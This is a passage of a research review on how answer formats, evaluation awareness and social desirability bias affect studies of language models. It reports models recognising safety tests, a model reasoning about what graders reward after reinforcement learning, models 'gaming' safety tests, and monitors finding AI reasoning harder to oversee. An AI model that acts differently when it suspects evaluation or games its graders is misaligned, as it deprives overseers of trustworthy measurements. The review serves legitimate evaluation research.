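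The copy added the sign to 99.7% of its MMLU answers and to 14.8% of its replies to real users' messages. On SG-Bench, it added the sign for 1.5% of direct requests and 18.9% of multiple-choice ones. The SG-Bench difference looks like an effect of format, but it almost disappeared without the identifying system prompt, when the rates were 0% for direct requests and 0.5% for multiple-choice ones.

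The sign seems to reflect awareness that a question is test-like. The copy added it to 72.4% of the prompts where the original model had remarked that the question was test-like, and to 16.5% of the rest. It added the sign less often than usual where the original had remarked on a tester (10.6% against 23.7%).

It could also reflect simpler differences between prompts, such as their format or wording. In the later stage of training, the examples of evaluation were benchmark prompts in their usual formats and the examples of ordinary use were user messages, much like the data behind Devbunova's standard probe. In BBH, a set of reasoning problems, every prompt starts with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word predicts the sign almost perfectly (AUROC 0.973).

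Donnelly and colleagues point out that the sign appeared in less than 1% of answers on every dataset when the system prompt told the copy that it was not being evaluated. So the copy doesn't react to format alone. But a rule such as "mark anything that looks like a benchmark, unless told otherwise" would produce the same result.

None of the ten probes reliably predicted the sign. The best had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets and was near chance on the two that contain deliberate hints of a test. These results count against the probes only if the sign accurately records what the copy judged. If the sign partly reflects a familiar layout, a probe could correctly detect evaluation awareness even when its output doesn't match the sign.

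### The reasons models give

A more direct approach is to ask a model why it thinks a prompt is a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, did this with six models from the Gemma 3, Phi-3 and Llama 3 families, ranging from 1 billion to about 14 billion parameters. Each model had to classify prompts as evaluation or real-world use and explain its reasoning step by step. Another model then sorted the explanations into four categories:

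- Task formatting, such as a multiple-choice layout or stiff, formal phrasing.
- Synthetic inputs, such as mock websites or oversimplified variable names.
- Memorisation, where the model recognises a known benchmark.
- Meta-reasoning, where it works out that someone wants to test a particular ability.

In the three models with fewer than 5 billion parameters, task formatting and synthetic inputs made up over 90% of the stated reasons. In the two largest, their share was about 60%, and memorisation and meta-reasoning accounted for about 35%.

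The 90% figure overstates the role of answer format. Mock websites, made-up names and formal phrasing would all remain after a researcher removed the answer options. Half of the prompts came from GSM8K and WildChat. GSM8K lists no options, so the models must have used other cues to identify its problems as tests.

Singh and Chaudhary also told the models to choose between evaluation and real use, so the answers show which cues the models cite when asked, not whether they would have made this distinction unprompted. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that the stated reasons may not be what produced the classification. A small model could pick a label for no clear reason and then cite the most visible feature of the prompt.

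They therefore used a second method, integrated gradients, on the two Phi-3 models. It estimates how much each token of a prompt contributes to F, the model's score for the answer "Evaluation" minus its score for "Deployment":

A_i = x_i · (1/50) Σ_k ∂F(kx/50) / ∂x_i, for k = 1 to 50

Here x is the prompt in the numerical form the model processes, and x_i is the part for token i. The method scales the prompt up from zero in 50 steps, measures at each step how much a small change in x_i would change F, and averages the results. In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the total contribution. Multiple-choice markers and formal phrasing were prominent among these tokens. In the larger Phi-3 Medium, the top 5% accounted for about 45%.

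The difference in concentration fits the idea that larger models use more of the context, but it comes from one pair of models. The prominence of format cues is weaker evidence, because Singh and Chaudhary generated the 300 test prompts specifically to contain task formatting and synthetic inputs.

They also tried to remove the cues with an editing program that swapped phrases associated with evaluation for ones associated with real use. On average, this changed a model's verdict from evaluation to real use for 48.2% of 200 prompts. Wording therefore influences the verdict, but about half of the prompts still looked like tests to the models. Some of the changes may have come from the rewording itself rather than the removal of cues, since neutral paraphrases significantly lowered accuracy in 13 of the 36 models on which Nayan and colleagues tested them.

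### Asking a model or waiting for it to comment

Researchers can test whether a model knows it is being tested by asking it directly or by waiting for it to bring up the possibility. Asking suggests the possibility to the model, while waiting misses any model that notices but doesn't comment. The two methods can even show opposite trends in awareness, one rising and the other falling.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found an example in two versions of Claude. Donnelly and colleagues quote the figures:

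| Model | Recognised an evaluation when asked afterwards | Mentioned being evaluated without being asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.5% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.5% | 2.3% |

Awareness more than tripled from one version to the next on the first measure but fell by almost four-fifths on the second. The newer model could evidently recognise more of the tests, but we can't tell whether it did so while working or only once the question prompted it to look back.

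The way researchers ask a model whether it is being tested also matters. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) either showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to be an evaluation, or continued a finished conversation and asked whether that had been an evaluation. The comparison is easier in one respect, because the model only has to pick the transcript that looks more artificial. But it is also a multiple-choice question, with the usual problems of that format, so Souly and colleagues randomised the order of the transcripts.

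The tests had no answer options. The models worked as coding agents, writing code and using software tools in what appeared to be a company that develops AI. Another model simulated the users and the tools' output. To find out why models suspected they were being tested, Souly and colleagues distinguished suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment from suspicion caused by the task.

When the simulation recreated ordinary coding tasks, the models could hardly tell the results from transcripts of real work. The best of them, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, picked the simulated transcript 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every model compared did so more often when the task offered an opportunity to sabotage safety research, so the task itself seems to have caused much of the suspicion.

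Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test without being asked in 26.5% of cases when it answered without reasoning first and in 36.3% when it reasoned first. For the pre-release Opus 4.5, the figures were 12.7% and 17.1%. These rates depend on whether researchers count the final attempt, any attempt or the average, because the model that ran the simulation could rewind a conversation and try again after the tested model expressed suspicion.

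### Newer models and free-form tests

The models in Souly and colleagues' simulation became suspicious without seeing any answer options, so removing a list does not necessarily hide a test.

A model's own remarks may also become a less useful sign that it suspects a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors oversee AI agents by reviewing their actions and written reasoning are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected. If written reasoning reveals less, researchers who rely on a model to mention a test will miss more cases in which it suspects one.

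In its own tests of a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic counted 43% of transcripts as evaluation-aware, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models (quoted in a blog post by cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). Anthropic's reviewers looked at the model's internal activity as well as its text, and they counted a transcript only if awareness appeared to shape a choice the model made. The 43% therefore leaves out transcripts in which the model recognised a test but carried on as before, and it can't be compared with the rates of unprompted remarks in Souly and colleagues' study.

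Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.

Most of the figures for frontier models come from safety tests with dramatic scenarios, which models may suspect of being tests more often than they would a survey question or an economic game. None of the studies that reported results separately by format included an economic game, so nobody has shown how often a model recognises one as an experiment, with or without a list of options. But removing the options would leave most of the cues that models responded to in free-form tasks. For example, a researcher who removes the list from a dictator game still asks the model to share hypothetical money with a stranger it will never meet.

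## Whether a model changes its answers to suit the test

Recognising a test is only the first of the four steps that inferred purpose requires. The table applies all four to the dictator game.

| Step | In the dictator game | How the step could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the study | The model infers that no real stranger will receive money | It treats the question as an ordinary request |
| Guess what the study measures | It infers that the researcher is measuring generosity | It takes the question for a test of game theory |
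| Guess the wanted answer | It decides that the researcher hopes for an even split | The researcher could just as well hope for a selfish answer, or a typically human one |
| Shift towards that answer | It gives 50 dollars instead of 30 | It gives 30 dollars anyway |

A model may guess what a test is for and change its answers to suit. This can explain a format effect only if a list of options makes the model more likely to guess the purpose, or to change its answers in response, than an open-ended question would. If the model guesses equally well and shifts its answers equally far in both formats, guessing the purpose won't make its answers differ between them.

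A plain list of options seems to give a model little help in guessing which answer the researcher wants. A list from 0 to 100 dollars in steps of 5, for example, includes selfish, fair and generous answers without favouring any of them. A Likert item may reveal more, because the researcher has to write a statement for the model to rate. The statement "I would give half" suggests that the researcher is especially interested in half.

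Most of the evidence on models concerns a related tendency, social desirability bias, which means giving answers that make the respondent look good. People can show this bias without guessing what the researcher hopes to find, as when someone hides a drinking habit from a survey.

### People who know what the experimenter expects

*On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (Orne, 1962) is the classic account of demand effects in people. Orne argued that volunteers want the experiment to succeed, so they look for its purpose and try to be "good subjects" by confirming the hypothesis.

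Orne's informal trials show how far subjects will cooperate. Acquaintances who had agreed to do a favour typically asked "Why?" when told it was five push-ups, while those who had agreed to take part in an experiment asked "Where?" In another trial, each subject received about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each sheet. The subjects were still working when the experimenter gave up after five and a half hours.

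These trials had only three or four people per group, and they demonstrate obedience more than guessing at the experiment's purpose. Orne reports a more relevant earlier study, in which the predicted effect appeared only in subjects who could state the hypothesis. But he suspected that very obvious cues can backfire, because subjects who know what the experimenter expects may overcorrect in an effort to be honest. Guessing the purpose could therefore push answers toward or away from the expected result.

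Orne counted the experimental procedure itself among the cues. Students who take the same test before and after a treatment know that the experimenter expects a change. A list of answer options could be a similar cue.

*Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments* (Zizzo, 2009) distinguishes social demand effects from purely cognitive ones. The cognitive kind seems to fit a language model better, since it doesn't require a wish to please anyone. Fleming and Zizzo describe subjects who try to make sense of an unfamiliar setting and rely on whatever cues it offers. This is close to the milder effect in Wang and colleagues' appendices, which doesn't require a guess about the study's purpose. Zizzo adds that demand effects usually threaten a study only when they push in the direction the researcher predicts.

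Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, tested whether knowing the hypothesis changes people's answers. They repeated five published experiments in surveys of more than 12,000 people. In one experiment, respondents read about a white supremacist group's request to hold a rally, and some read a version that stressed free speech. Before the experiment, Mummolo and Peterson told some respondents, chosen at random, what the researchers expected to find. They then calculated

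demand effect = (T_informed − C_informed) − (T_uninformed − C_uninformed)

Here T is the average answer of people who received the treatment, such as the free-speech version, and C is the average for those who did not. If the free-speech version raises support for the rally by 10 points among uninformed people and by 16 points among informed people, the demand effect is 6 points.

Telling respondents the hypothesis did not make the results more favourable to it. The only borderline change, in an experiment on partisan news, was in the opposite direction and did not recur in a second survey. Mummolo and Peterson also offered some respondents a 25-cent bonus for answers that supported the hypothesis. Among workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, the bonus raised the treatment effect by 14 percentage points in one experiment and by about 5 in another. It had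 no detectable effect on respondents from a commercial survey company.

Inattention may partly explain why the respondents were unaffected. Without any hint, 33% of them picked the right hypothesis from a list of six or seven. In the first survey, telling respondents the hypothesis raised that share by only 14 points in one experiment and 19 in the other. People who didn't take in the hypothesis couldn't act on it, which reduced any measured effect. A language model doesn't skim its prompt, so we can't assume it would be equally unaffected.

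Economic experiments have produced similar results. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018) manipulated what people believed about the researchers' aims in 11 classic tasks. Their bounds on the effect averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which they consider modest. In a review, *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) also conclude that the potential impact is limited.

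### One personality question or twenty

Much larger shifts appear in language models. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave eight models a 100-item personality questionnaire in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, the study that later work builds on. The questionnaire covers the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel distress). People generally consider high scores desirable on every trait except neuroticism.

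Salecha and colleagues had the models rate each item on a five-point scale. They varied how many items a model received at once, from 1 to 20, and started a new conversation for each batch.

The table shows GPT-4's scores. For comparison, the last column gives human averages from a different Big Five questionnaire, as reported in *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*.

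| Trait | GPT-4, one item at a time | GPT-4, 20 items at a time | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 3.98 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 3.55 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 3.18 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 3.66 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 3.04 |

GPT-4's scores moved in the desirable direction on all five traits, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. A shift that large would take a person from the middle of the population to above roughly 88% of it. When Salecha and colleagues compared one item with ten, all eight models shifted, by between 0.18 standard deviations (Llama 2) and 1.06 (GPT-4).

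They attribute the shift to the models recognising that someone is evaluating their personality. Given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time, compared with 55% for PaLM 2 and 45% for GPT-3.5. However, recognition is only loosely related to the size of the shift. Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 0.29 standard deviations, less than PaLM 2 (0.36) or GPT-3.5 (0.48). If the recognition result for Claude 3 applies to Haiku, it recognised the survey more often than either of them.

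The best evidence for Salecha and colleagues' explanation comes from prompts that named the survey. When they told GPT-4 that it was completing a Big Five personality survey, its answers shifted even if it received only one item, about as much as when it received five items without the label. The shift also persisted when they reworded the items, shuffled them or changed the temperature.

They also checked whether the models were simply agreeing more. The standard questionnaire mixes items where agreement raises the trait score with reverse-coded items, where agreement lowers it. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.15 standard deviations when every item was of the first kind, and by 0.54 when every item was reverse-coded using negations. A growing tendency to agree can't explain the whole shift, because on reverse-coded items it would have made GPT-4 look less open, conscientious, outgoing and agreeable.

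A tendency to agree doesn't explain the smaller shift on reverse-coded items well either. If it did, the standard mixture should have produced a shift between 0.54 and 1.15, but the shift was 1.22. The negations may have affected the answers in some other way, for example by making the items harder to interpret.

These results don't show whether a Likert scale reveals a study's purpose. GPT-4 used the same five-point scale whether it received one item or 20, so the scale alone can't have caused the difference. Either the extra items or the label did. Twenty open-ended questions about parties, worries and unfinished chores would supply many of the same cues. The scale could still strengthen the effect, but testing that would require a comparison with open-ended answers.

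The shift is also not quite a demand effect. Mummolo and Peterson distinguish social desirability bias from demand effects because the socially desirable answer may not be the one the researcher hopes for. A personality researcher has no obvious reason to hope for an unusually agreeable model. Salecha and colleagues' results are evidence that a model can recognise a type of test and that its answers shift when it has the cues to recognise it, but they don't show that the model guesses what the researcher wants.

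### Other reasons for the shift

The answers to single items may contain very little information, although calling the shift a bias suggests that they are the truer ones. GPT-4's single-item scores were close to 3, the midpoint, for most traits. A model that always answers "neither agree nor disagree" would score exactly 3, and so would one that agrees with every item on an evenly balanced questionnaire. The additional items may have given GPT-4 enough context to start portraying a particular kind of person.

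Another possibility is that a model makes its answers within one prompt consistent with one another. When it answers 20 items in a single reply, its earlier ratings affect the later ones. If it has just rated itself as organised, it is more likely to give itself a high rating for finishing tasks. This could magnify a slight initial lean, and GPT-4's single-item scores did lean in the desirable direction on four of the five traits. Extraversion fits less well because it started at exactly 3.00 before rising to 3.74, so the influence would have to come from answers about the other traits.

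Naming the survey changed GPT-4's answer even when it was given only one item. Consistency can't explain that change, since there were no other answers to be consistent with, but it could contribute when there are many items. GPT-4's shift grew from 1.06 standard deviations with ten items to 1.20 with 20. Better recognition of the survey can't account for much of that growth, because GPT-4 already recognised it more than 90% of the time with five items.

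The label itself may lead the model to infer that someone is judging it. It may also, without any such inference, make the output resemble the flattering answers that people tend to give in such surveys.

*Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) raises the same problem. O'Malley asked four OpenAI models from 2024 to answer health questionnaires as a random member of the public, giving them either one item at a time or the whole questionnaire, with 100 trials of each. Scores shifted significantly in the socially desirable direction in 14 of 16 comparisons. The table shows some of the results, with population averages for reference.

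| Questionnaire | Model | One item at a time | Whole questionnaire | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0 to 21) | GPT-4o mini | 15.8 | 7.7 | about 3 |
| Anxiety (0 to 21) | o1 | 13.3 | 10.1 | about 3 |
| Healthy lifestyle (up to 100) | GPT-4o | 64.4 | 72.6 | 73.9 |
| Hazardous drinking | o1 | 11.7 | 7.2 | 3.8 |
| Hazardous drinking | GPT-4o mini | 2.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |

Giving a model the whole questionnaire brought its score closer to the population average in all 14 cases, so the more desirable answers were also more realistic. A random member of the public is unlikely to be severely anxious, and a model that recognises an anxiety questionnaire may simply portray an ordinary person better. This would also explain why GPT-4o mini reported more drinking when it received the whole questionnaire, which social desirability can't explain. The population averages come from particular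 samples, and O'Malley warns against formal comparisons with them, but the gaps in the anxiety scores are too large for the choice of sample to matter much.

The same account doesn't explain GPT-4's personality scores. With 20 items, the scores moved away from the human average on every trait except openness. Social desirability remains the better explanation for them, although the human averages come from a different questionnaire.

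O'Malley considers other explanations. The longer prompt may have led the models to write in a more clinical style, or the mixture of items may have balanced out their tone. With little context, a model may also favour the middle of a scale. On the anxiety questionnaire, seven answers halfway between 0 and 3 add up to 10.5, more than three times the population average. But middling answers can't explain the drinking scores of the GPT-4o models, which started at 2.5 and 3.0 on a scale from 0 to 40. O'Malley concludes that the design can't show whether the models guessed the test's purpose or were responding to these other effects. Surrounding a single health item with neutral filler could help separate them, because the prompt would be equally long but reveal less about the purpose.

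Newer models still describe themselves favourably. In the study that supplied the human averages, GPT-5 scored 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, although its 3.10 for extraversion was slightly below the human average. These scores come from one procedure, so we can't tell from them whether GPT-5 would answer differently if it were less able to recognise the test.

### Choosing between equally flattering statements

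Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, found that replacing a Likert scale with another closed format can greatly reduce answers that make a model look good. This suggests that listed options in general aren't the cause of such answers.

The researchers tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, with 60 statements from the same source as Salecha and colleagues' questionnaire. Each model played 50 invented people whose Big Five scores the researchers had set in advance. It completed the questionnaire once when told to be honest and once when told to make a really good impression. Because the second instruction tells the model what to aim for, the test measures how far a model can shift its answers, not whether it would guess which answers are wanted.

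The models answered in two formats. On the Likert scale, they rated each of the 60 statements from 1 (very inaccurate) to 7 (very accurate). In the graded forced-choice format, they saw the same statements in 30 pairs and used a seven-point scale to indicate which statement in each pair described them better and by how much.

Okada and colleagues paired statements about different traits that were almost equally flattering, such as "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily". To find such pairs, they had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate each statement's desirability from 1 to 9. The two statements in a pair never differed by more than 0.18 points. As a check, they also had the two models rate 100 trait adjectives, and these ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.95.

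The matching works because the answer depends on the difference between two statements. Suppose the left statement fits the invented person to degree L and the right one to degree R, and the wish to look good adds the same amount s to the appeal of each. The comparison is then

(R + s) − (L + s) = R − L

and the wish to look good drops out. On a Likert scale, the model rates each statement separately, so s raises the rating of every flattering statement.

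Nine models and five traits gave 45 comparisons between honest and flattering answers in each format. On the Likert scale, all 45 shifted significantly in the desirable direction. In the forced-choice format, only four shifts were significant. The other 41 may not have been zero, because with 50 invented people and a correction for so many comparisons, a shift had to reach roughly half a standard deviation across those people to count as significant. Okada and colleagues note that some models kept a noticeable bias.

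The protection came with some loss of accuracy. When the researchers compared each model's estimated scores under honest instructions with the scores they had assigned to the invented people, the Likert scale was often more accurate than forced choice. Most forced-choice results still had a correlation of at least 0.50 with the assigned scores, which the researchers treat as acceptable. The comparison was also slightly unfair to forced choice, because its 30 pairs give only 30 answers and the Likert version gives 60.

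Okada and colleagues recommend the Likert scale when nothing encourages a model to give flattering answers, and matched pairs of equally flattering statements when something might. Both formats are closed and use seven ordered points, so the difference between them most plausibly comes from the matching. Matching removes the more flattering option without making the model more honest.

The method also depends on knowing which answers the model might favour. Okada and colleagues could match statements for social desirability because people broadly agree on what is socially desirable. A researcher worried that a model will guess a specific hypothesis would have to match the options on how well they fit it, which is harder to rate. The study had no open-ended condition, so it can't show whether free answers would be more or less flattering than answers in either format.

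### Whether training could teach models to guess what is wanted

One hypothesis is that reinforcement learning teaches a model to act on its guess about a test's purpose. In this kind of training, a person or program scores the model's outputs, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The model has already learned from text about tests, graders and AI training. Because no scoring system is perfect, a model that works out what the grader is looking for will sometimes score higher than one that simply does the task. Training would then reinforce the guessing, even though nobody intended it and the model had no prior goal of scoring well. If the habit carried over to surveys, the model would look for the answer the researchers want.

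In Mummolo and Peterson's surveys, Mechanical Turk workers did not help confirm the hypothesis when they were only told what it was, but they sometimes did when they were paid a bonus for it. This is a loose parallel to language models, which reinforcement learning has repeatedly rewarded for satisfying a grader.

Some direct evidence comes from *Stress-Testing Deliberative Alignment*, a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The study compared versions of an experimental model from early and late in reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. The early version explicitly reasoned about being evaluated in 2.0% of runs, and the late version did so in 20.6%. In some runs, the late version also speculated about what the scoring might reward.

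This fits the hypothesis, but it concerns one experimental model in tests of misconduct, not surveys. More frequent reasoning about a grader also doesn't show that the model's answers changed as a result. And a model might reason about the grader for a different reason, to protect goals of its own.

Survey results are mixed on whether reinforcement learning makes models shift their answers more. Salecha and colleagues found larger shifts in newer models, with 0.98 standard deviations for Llama 3 and 0.18 for Llama 2. But the two also differ in training data and other ways, so reinforcement learning may not be the reason. In O'Malley's study, the o1 models had extra reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning. If that training encouraged guessing, they should have shifted further than the GPT-4o models. They did on drinking, but o1 had the smallest shifts of all four models on anxiety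 and depression.

A simpler explanation is that developers train models to be helpful and inoffensive, and such models describe themselves as pleasant. Okada and colleagues consider flattering questionnaire answers unsurprising for this reason. This explanation doesn't depend on the model detecting that it is being tested, but by itself it doesn't explain why GPT-4's answers became more flattering when it received more items.

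An experiment can separate a tendency to satisfy the researcher from a general tendency to look good only if the two would lead to opposite answers. For example, a prompt could imply that the researcher expects models to be selfish. A model that tries to satisfy the researcher should then keep more of the money in a dictator game, while one that only tries to look good should not. Salecha and colleagues, O'Malley, and Okada and colleagues all studied shifts towards the socially desirable answer, so their results can't distinguish between the two tendencies.

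## Choosing a format and testing what it changed

The fourth premise is that open-ended questions keep models from recalling training material and from inferring a question's purpose. Wang and colleagues need something like it to recommend open-ended answers "whenever feasible". The premise is too strong, because models can recall training material without seeing any options, and they also suspect they are being tested when no options are listed. Open-ended questions could still be the safer choice if they distort answers less than lists of options do, but that depends on what a researcher wants to conclude.

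### Matching the format to the conclusion

In discussing validity, the testing theorist Messick emphasized the inferences people draw from a test's scores rather than the test itself. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) applies this view to the automatic scoring of machine-written text. The same view applies to answer formats, because a format that supports one conclusion may be useless for another.

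Suppose a model gives a stranger $30 when it answers freely and $50 when it picks from a list. The $30 answer is a reliable guide to what the model would suggest to users who ask in a similarly open way, but comparing the model with students who picked from the same list requires the $50 answer.

| What the researcher wants to know | Format that fits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model tells ordinary users | Open-ended questions in users' own wording | Free replies are harder to score |
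| How the model compares with people who filled in a scale | The same scale, with the same wording and order | Equal averages can hide different patterns of answers |
| Whether the model knows a fact | A short free answer, or options that appear only after the model has reasoned | A grader may reject a correct answer in unexpected words |
| What the model picks from a menu, such as a list of products | The menu itself, in several orders | The result may not extend to other menus |

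The second row needs care even when the scales match. Merzlyakova and colleagues note that people often use the midpoint of a scale to express neutrality, but the three models in their study gave ratings on both sides of it, even when a text contained too little information to decide. The opposing ratings partly cancelled out, so the average looked neutral although many answers were not.

Preferences are harder to test because there is no answer key and often no human answer for the model to match. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) borrows a method from economists who value goods that nobody sells, such as clean rivers. The economists check whether answers respond to what should matter, such as the price, and whether different ways of asking lead to the same conclusion.

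Alexander and Kling had six models advise a household on whether to vote for cleaner water at a given yearly tax, payable for five years. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes every time, even when the tax was 3,000 dollars a year and the household earned 75,000. In an earlier round, they asked for the highest tax the household should accept. Haiku's median answers ranged from 575 to 1,650 dollars, even though that household earned more, at 100,000 dollars. GPT-4o mini's medians in that round ranged from 400 to 1,200 dollars, but it voted yes 87% of the time at 3,000.

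The open-ended question looks better here, since votes that don't change with the price can't measure value. But the open-ended answers weren't stable either. Letting the models reason before naming a figure, instead of replying with only an amount, made Haiku's answers 2.8 times as large and GPT-4o's 2.3 times as large.

The yes/no format worked much better for the two newest models. Claude Sonnet 5 never voted yes at 3,000 dollars and GPT-5.6 Terra did so 8% of the time, while both usually accepted low taxes. Alexander and Kling always listed "No" before "Yes", so a bias towards one position or word could explain why Haiku's votes didn't depend on the price. They didn't put the open-ended question to the newest models, so it's unclear whether the two formats would now give similar results.

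Passing such tests shows that a model's answers are coherent, but those answers may still be incorrect or unlike most people's. Sonnet 5's valuations were about four times the human average and Terra's about six times. Neither format shows what a model would do if it could spend the household's money itself.

### The case for open-ended answers

*Too Open for Opinion?* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for free text. It is about social simulation, in which a model plays the part of survey respondents. Of the 53 such studies it covers, only 11 included any free text and only four relied mainly on it.

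They mainly argue that a list of options steers answers into the researcher's categories. A model answering a question about climate policy in its own words might mention scientific uncertainty, duties to future generations or the responsibilities of particular countries. A scale from "agree" to "disagree" can't record any of these. Such steering would be a reason to prefer open-ended questions even if both of Wang and colleagues' explanations were wrong, because it doesn't depend on memory or on guessing the study's purpose.

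Free text can also show that a model misread the question. In the dictator game, a model might give the stranger 50 dollars and explain that the stranger could otherwise reject the offer, which is only possible in the ultimatum game. An answer of just "50" would not show this confusion. The explanation may not be what produced the answer, but it is still useful to know that the model mistook the rules.

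Ma, Cao and colleagues ran no experiments, and they draw much of their argument from research on people, some of which may not carry over to models. For example, they expect free text to capture respondents' individuality. But *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found that, on an open survey question about how drone operators should handle people's data, model-written answers were more alike than human ones. The model-written answers typically covered four themes and the human answers one, yet the average similarity in meaning was 0.535 between model-written answers and 0.347 between human ones. Removing the options gives researchers longer answers, but not necessarily the variety of a human population.

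Ma, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that most evidence of bias in simulated respondents comes from closed formats. It is still unclear whether free text would reduce or amplify those biases.

### What open-ended answers cost

A free-text reply may not contain an answer. *GYROval* describes a spot check of GPT-4 on CDEval, a test of cultural values, in which five of six replies were balanced and expressed no preference. Such replies are a finding for a researcher who studies what users read, but missing data for one who wants to place the model on the same scale as people.

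An example from Merzlyakova and colleagues shows how answer format affects a measure of bias. In a short story, a girl finds her maths class too easy, while a boy fears he will fail because maths is too hard. Asked "Who is bad at math?", Mistral-7B picked the expected answer, "The boy", from a list, but replied in free text that the story did not directly indicate this. Gemma-3-12B picked "Undetermined" from the list and wrote "The boy" in free text.

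The model that sorted the free-text replies put refusals, remarks about ambiguity, vague answers and replies that missed the point in a single "unknown" category. Merzlyakova and colleagues therefore warn that bias scores may be lower in free text because less of the bias is detected, even if the underlying bias is no lower.

Leaving out invalid replies doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 100 open-ended runs of the dictator game produce 40 refusals and 30 even splits. Even splits make up 50% of the valid answers but only 30% of all replies. If the same model almost never refuses when given a list of options, the percentages of valid answers in the two formats are based on different shares of the replies.

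Grading adds errors of its own. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a grader's mistakes change the expected score:

expected score = (a + r − 1) × t + (1 − r)

Here, t is the true share of correct answers, a is the chance that the grader accepts a correct answer, and r is the chance that it rejects an incorrect one. In their example, the grader wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones, so a is 0.9 and r is 0.7. A model that is right 50% of the time then scores 60%, and one that is right 90% of the time scores 84%.

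A model that is right half the time in both formats will appear 10 points better in free text if the multiple-choice version needs no grader. The same formula applies to opinions if "correct" is replaced with "agrees with the proposition".

A researcher who knows the error rates can reverse the calculation:

t = (score + r − 1) / (a + r − 1)

For a score of 60%, this gives (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 50%. To estimate the error rates, people have to label a sample of the replies. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, it takes about 200 labels to get a 95% interval 10 points wide, however many replies the grader has marked. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), researchers routinely report such scores without a correction or an interval.

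Open-ended answers take much less work to score when they are numbers. A simple program can read "50 dollars" reliably, so open-ended questions are easier to use in an economic game than in a study of political essays.

Free text is also hard to compare with existing human data. Ma, Cao and colleagues point out that most surveys contain only a few free-text fields, so there are few human answers to compare with a model's. They add that how researchers categorise free text can dramatically shape the findings. The researcher's categories can therefore still affect the result, even though the model answers without seeing them.

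### Tasks that need options

Wang and colleagues make an exception for tasks such as the Linda problem, where the respondent compares two statements about a bank teller. A researcher could drop the letters A and B and ask for a free-text reply, but the question would still contain both possible answers.

Researchers can instead ask for the probability of each statement in a separate conversation, with any number from 0 to 100 as the answer. If the model gives 20% for the bank teller and 35% for the feminist bank teller, its estimates contradict each other. This removes the choice between the statements, but it tests something slightly different, whether separate estimates are consistent, so a model could pass one version and fail the other.

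Lists of options can also work better than free text when the researcher uses them to remove a known bias. For example, asking the model to choose between two equally flattering statements removes social desirability bias, and free text has no obvious equivalent.

### Free text against restricted choice

In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) tested whether letting a model answer in free text and then classifying the answer works better than restricting the model to a set of options. They gave 10 open models descriptions of real survey respondents, with details such as age and political views, and had the models predict each person's answer. Three surveys asked about vote choice in the United States or Germany, and a fourth asked seven Likert-type questions about social and cultural change. The study produced 32 million simulated answers.

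The study compared eight methods. Three read the model's answer from the probabilities of its next token. Three others restrict the model to valid output, which can be one option, reasoning followed by an option, or a probability for every option. The last two let the model write freely, then have the same model assign its text to one option or convert it into probabilities.

The table shows how much five of the methods improved on the popular method of reading the first token's probabilities. The figures are in standard deviations, combined across the four surveys, and higher is better.

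| Method | Match with individual people | Stability when the options change form or order | Match with groups of people | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted choice | 1.54 | 1.18 | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Reasoning, then restricted choice | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.30 |
| A probability for every option | 1.44 | 0.66 | 1.43 | 1.10 |
| Free text, then one option | 1.44 | 1.38 | 0.88 | 1.28 |
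| Free text, then probabilities | 1.27 | 0.93 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Ahnert and colleagues conclude that the restricted methods perform best overall and suggest trying them first, partly because free text takes orders of magnitude more computing time. They found that asking the model for a probability for every option best matched how groups of people answered.

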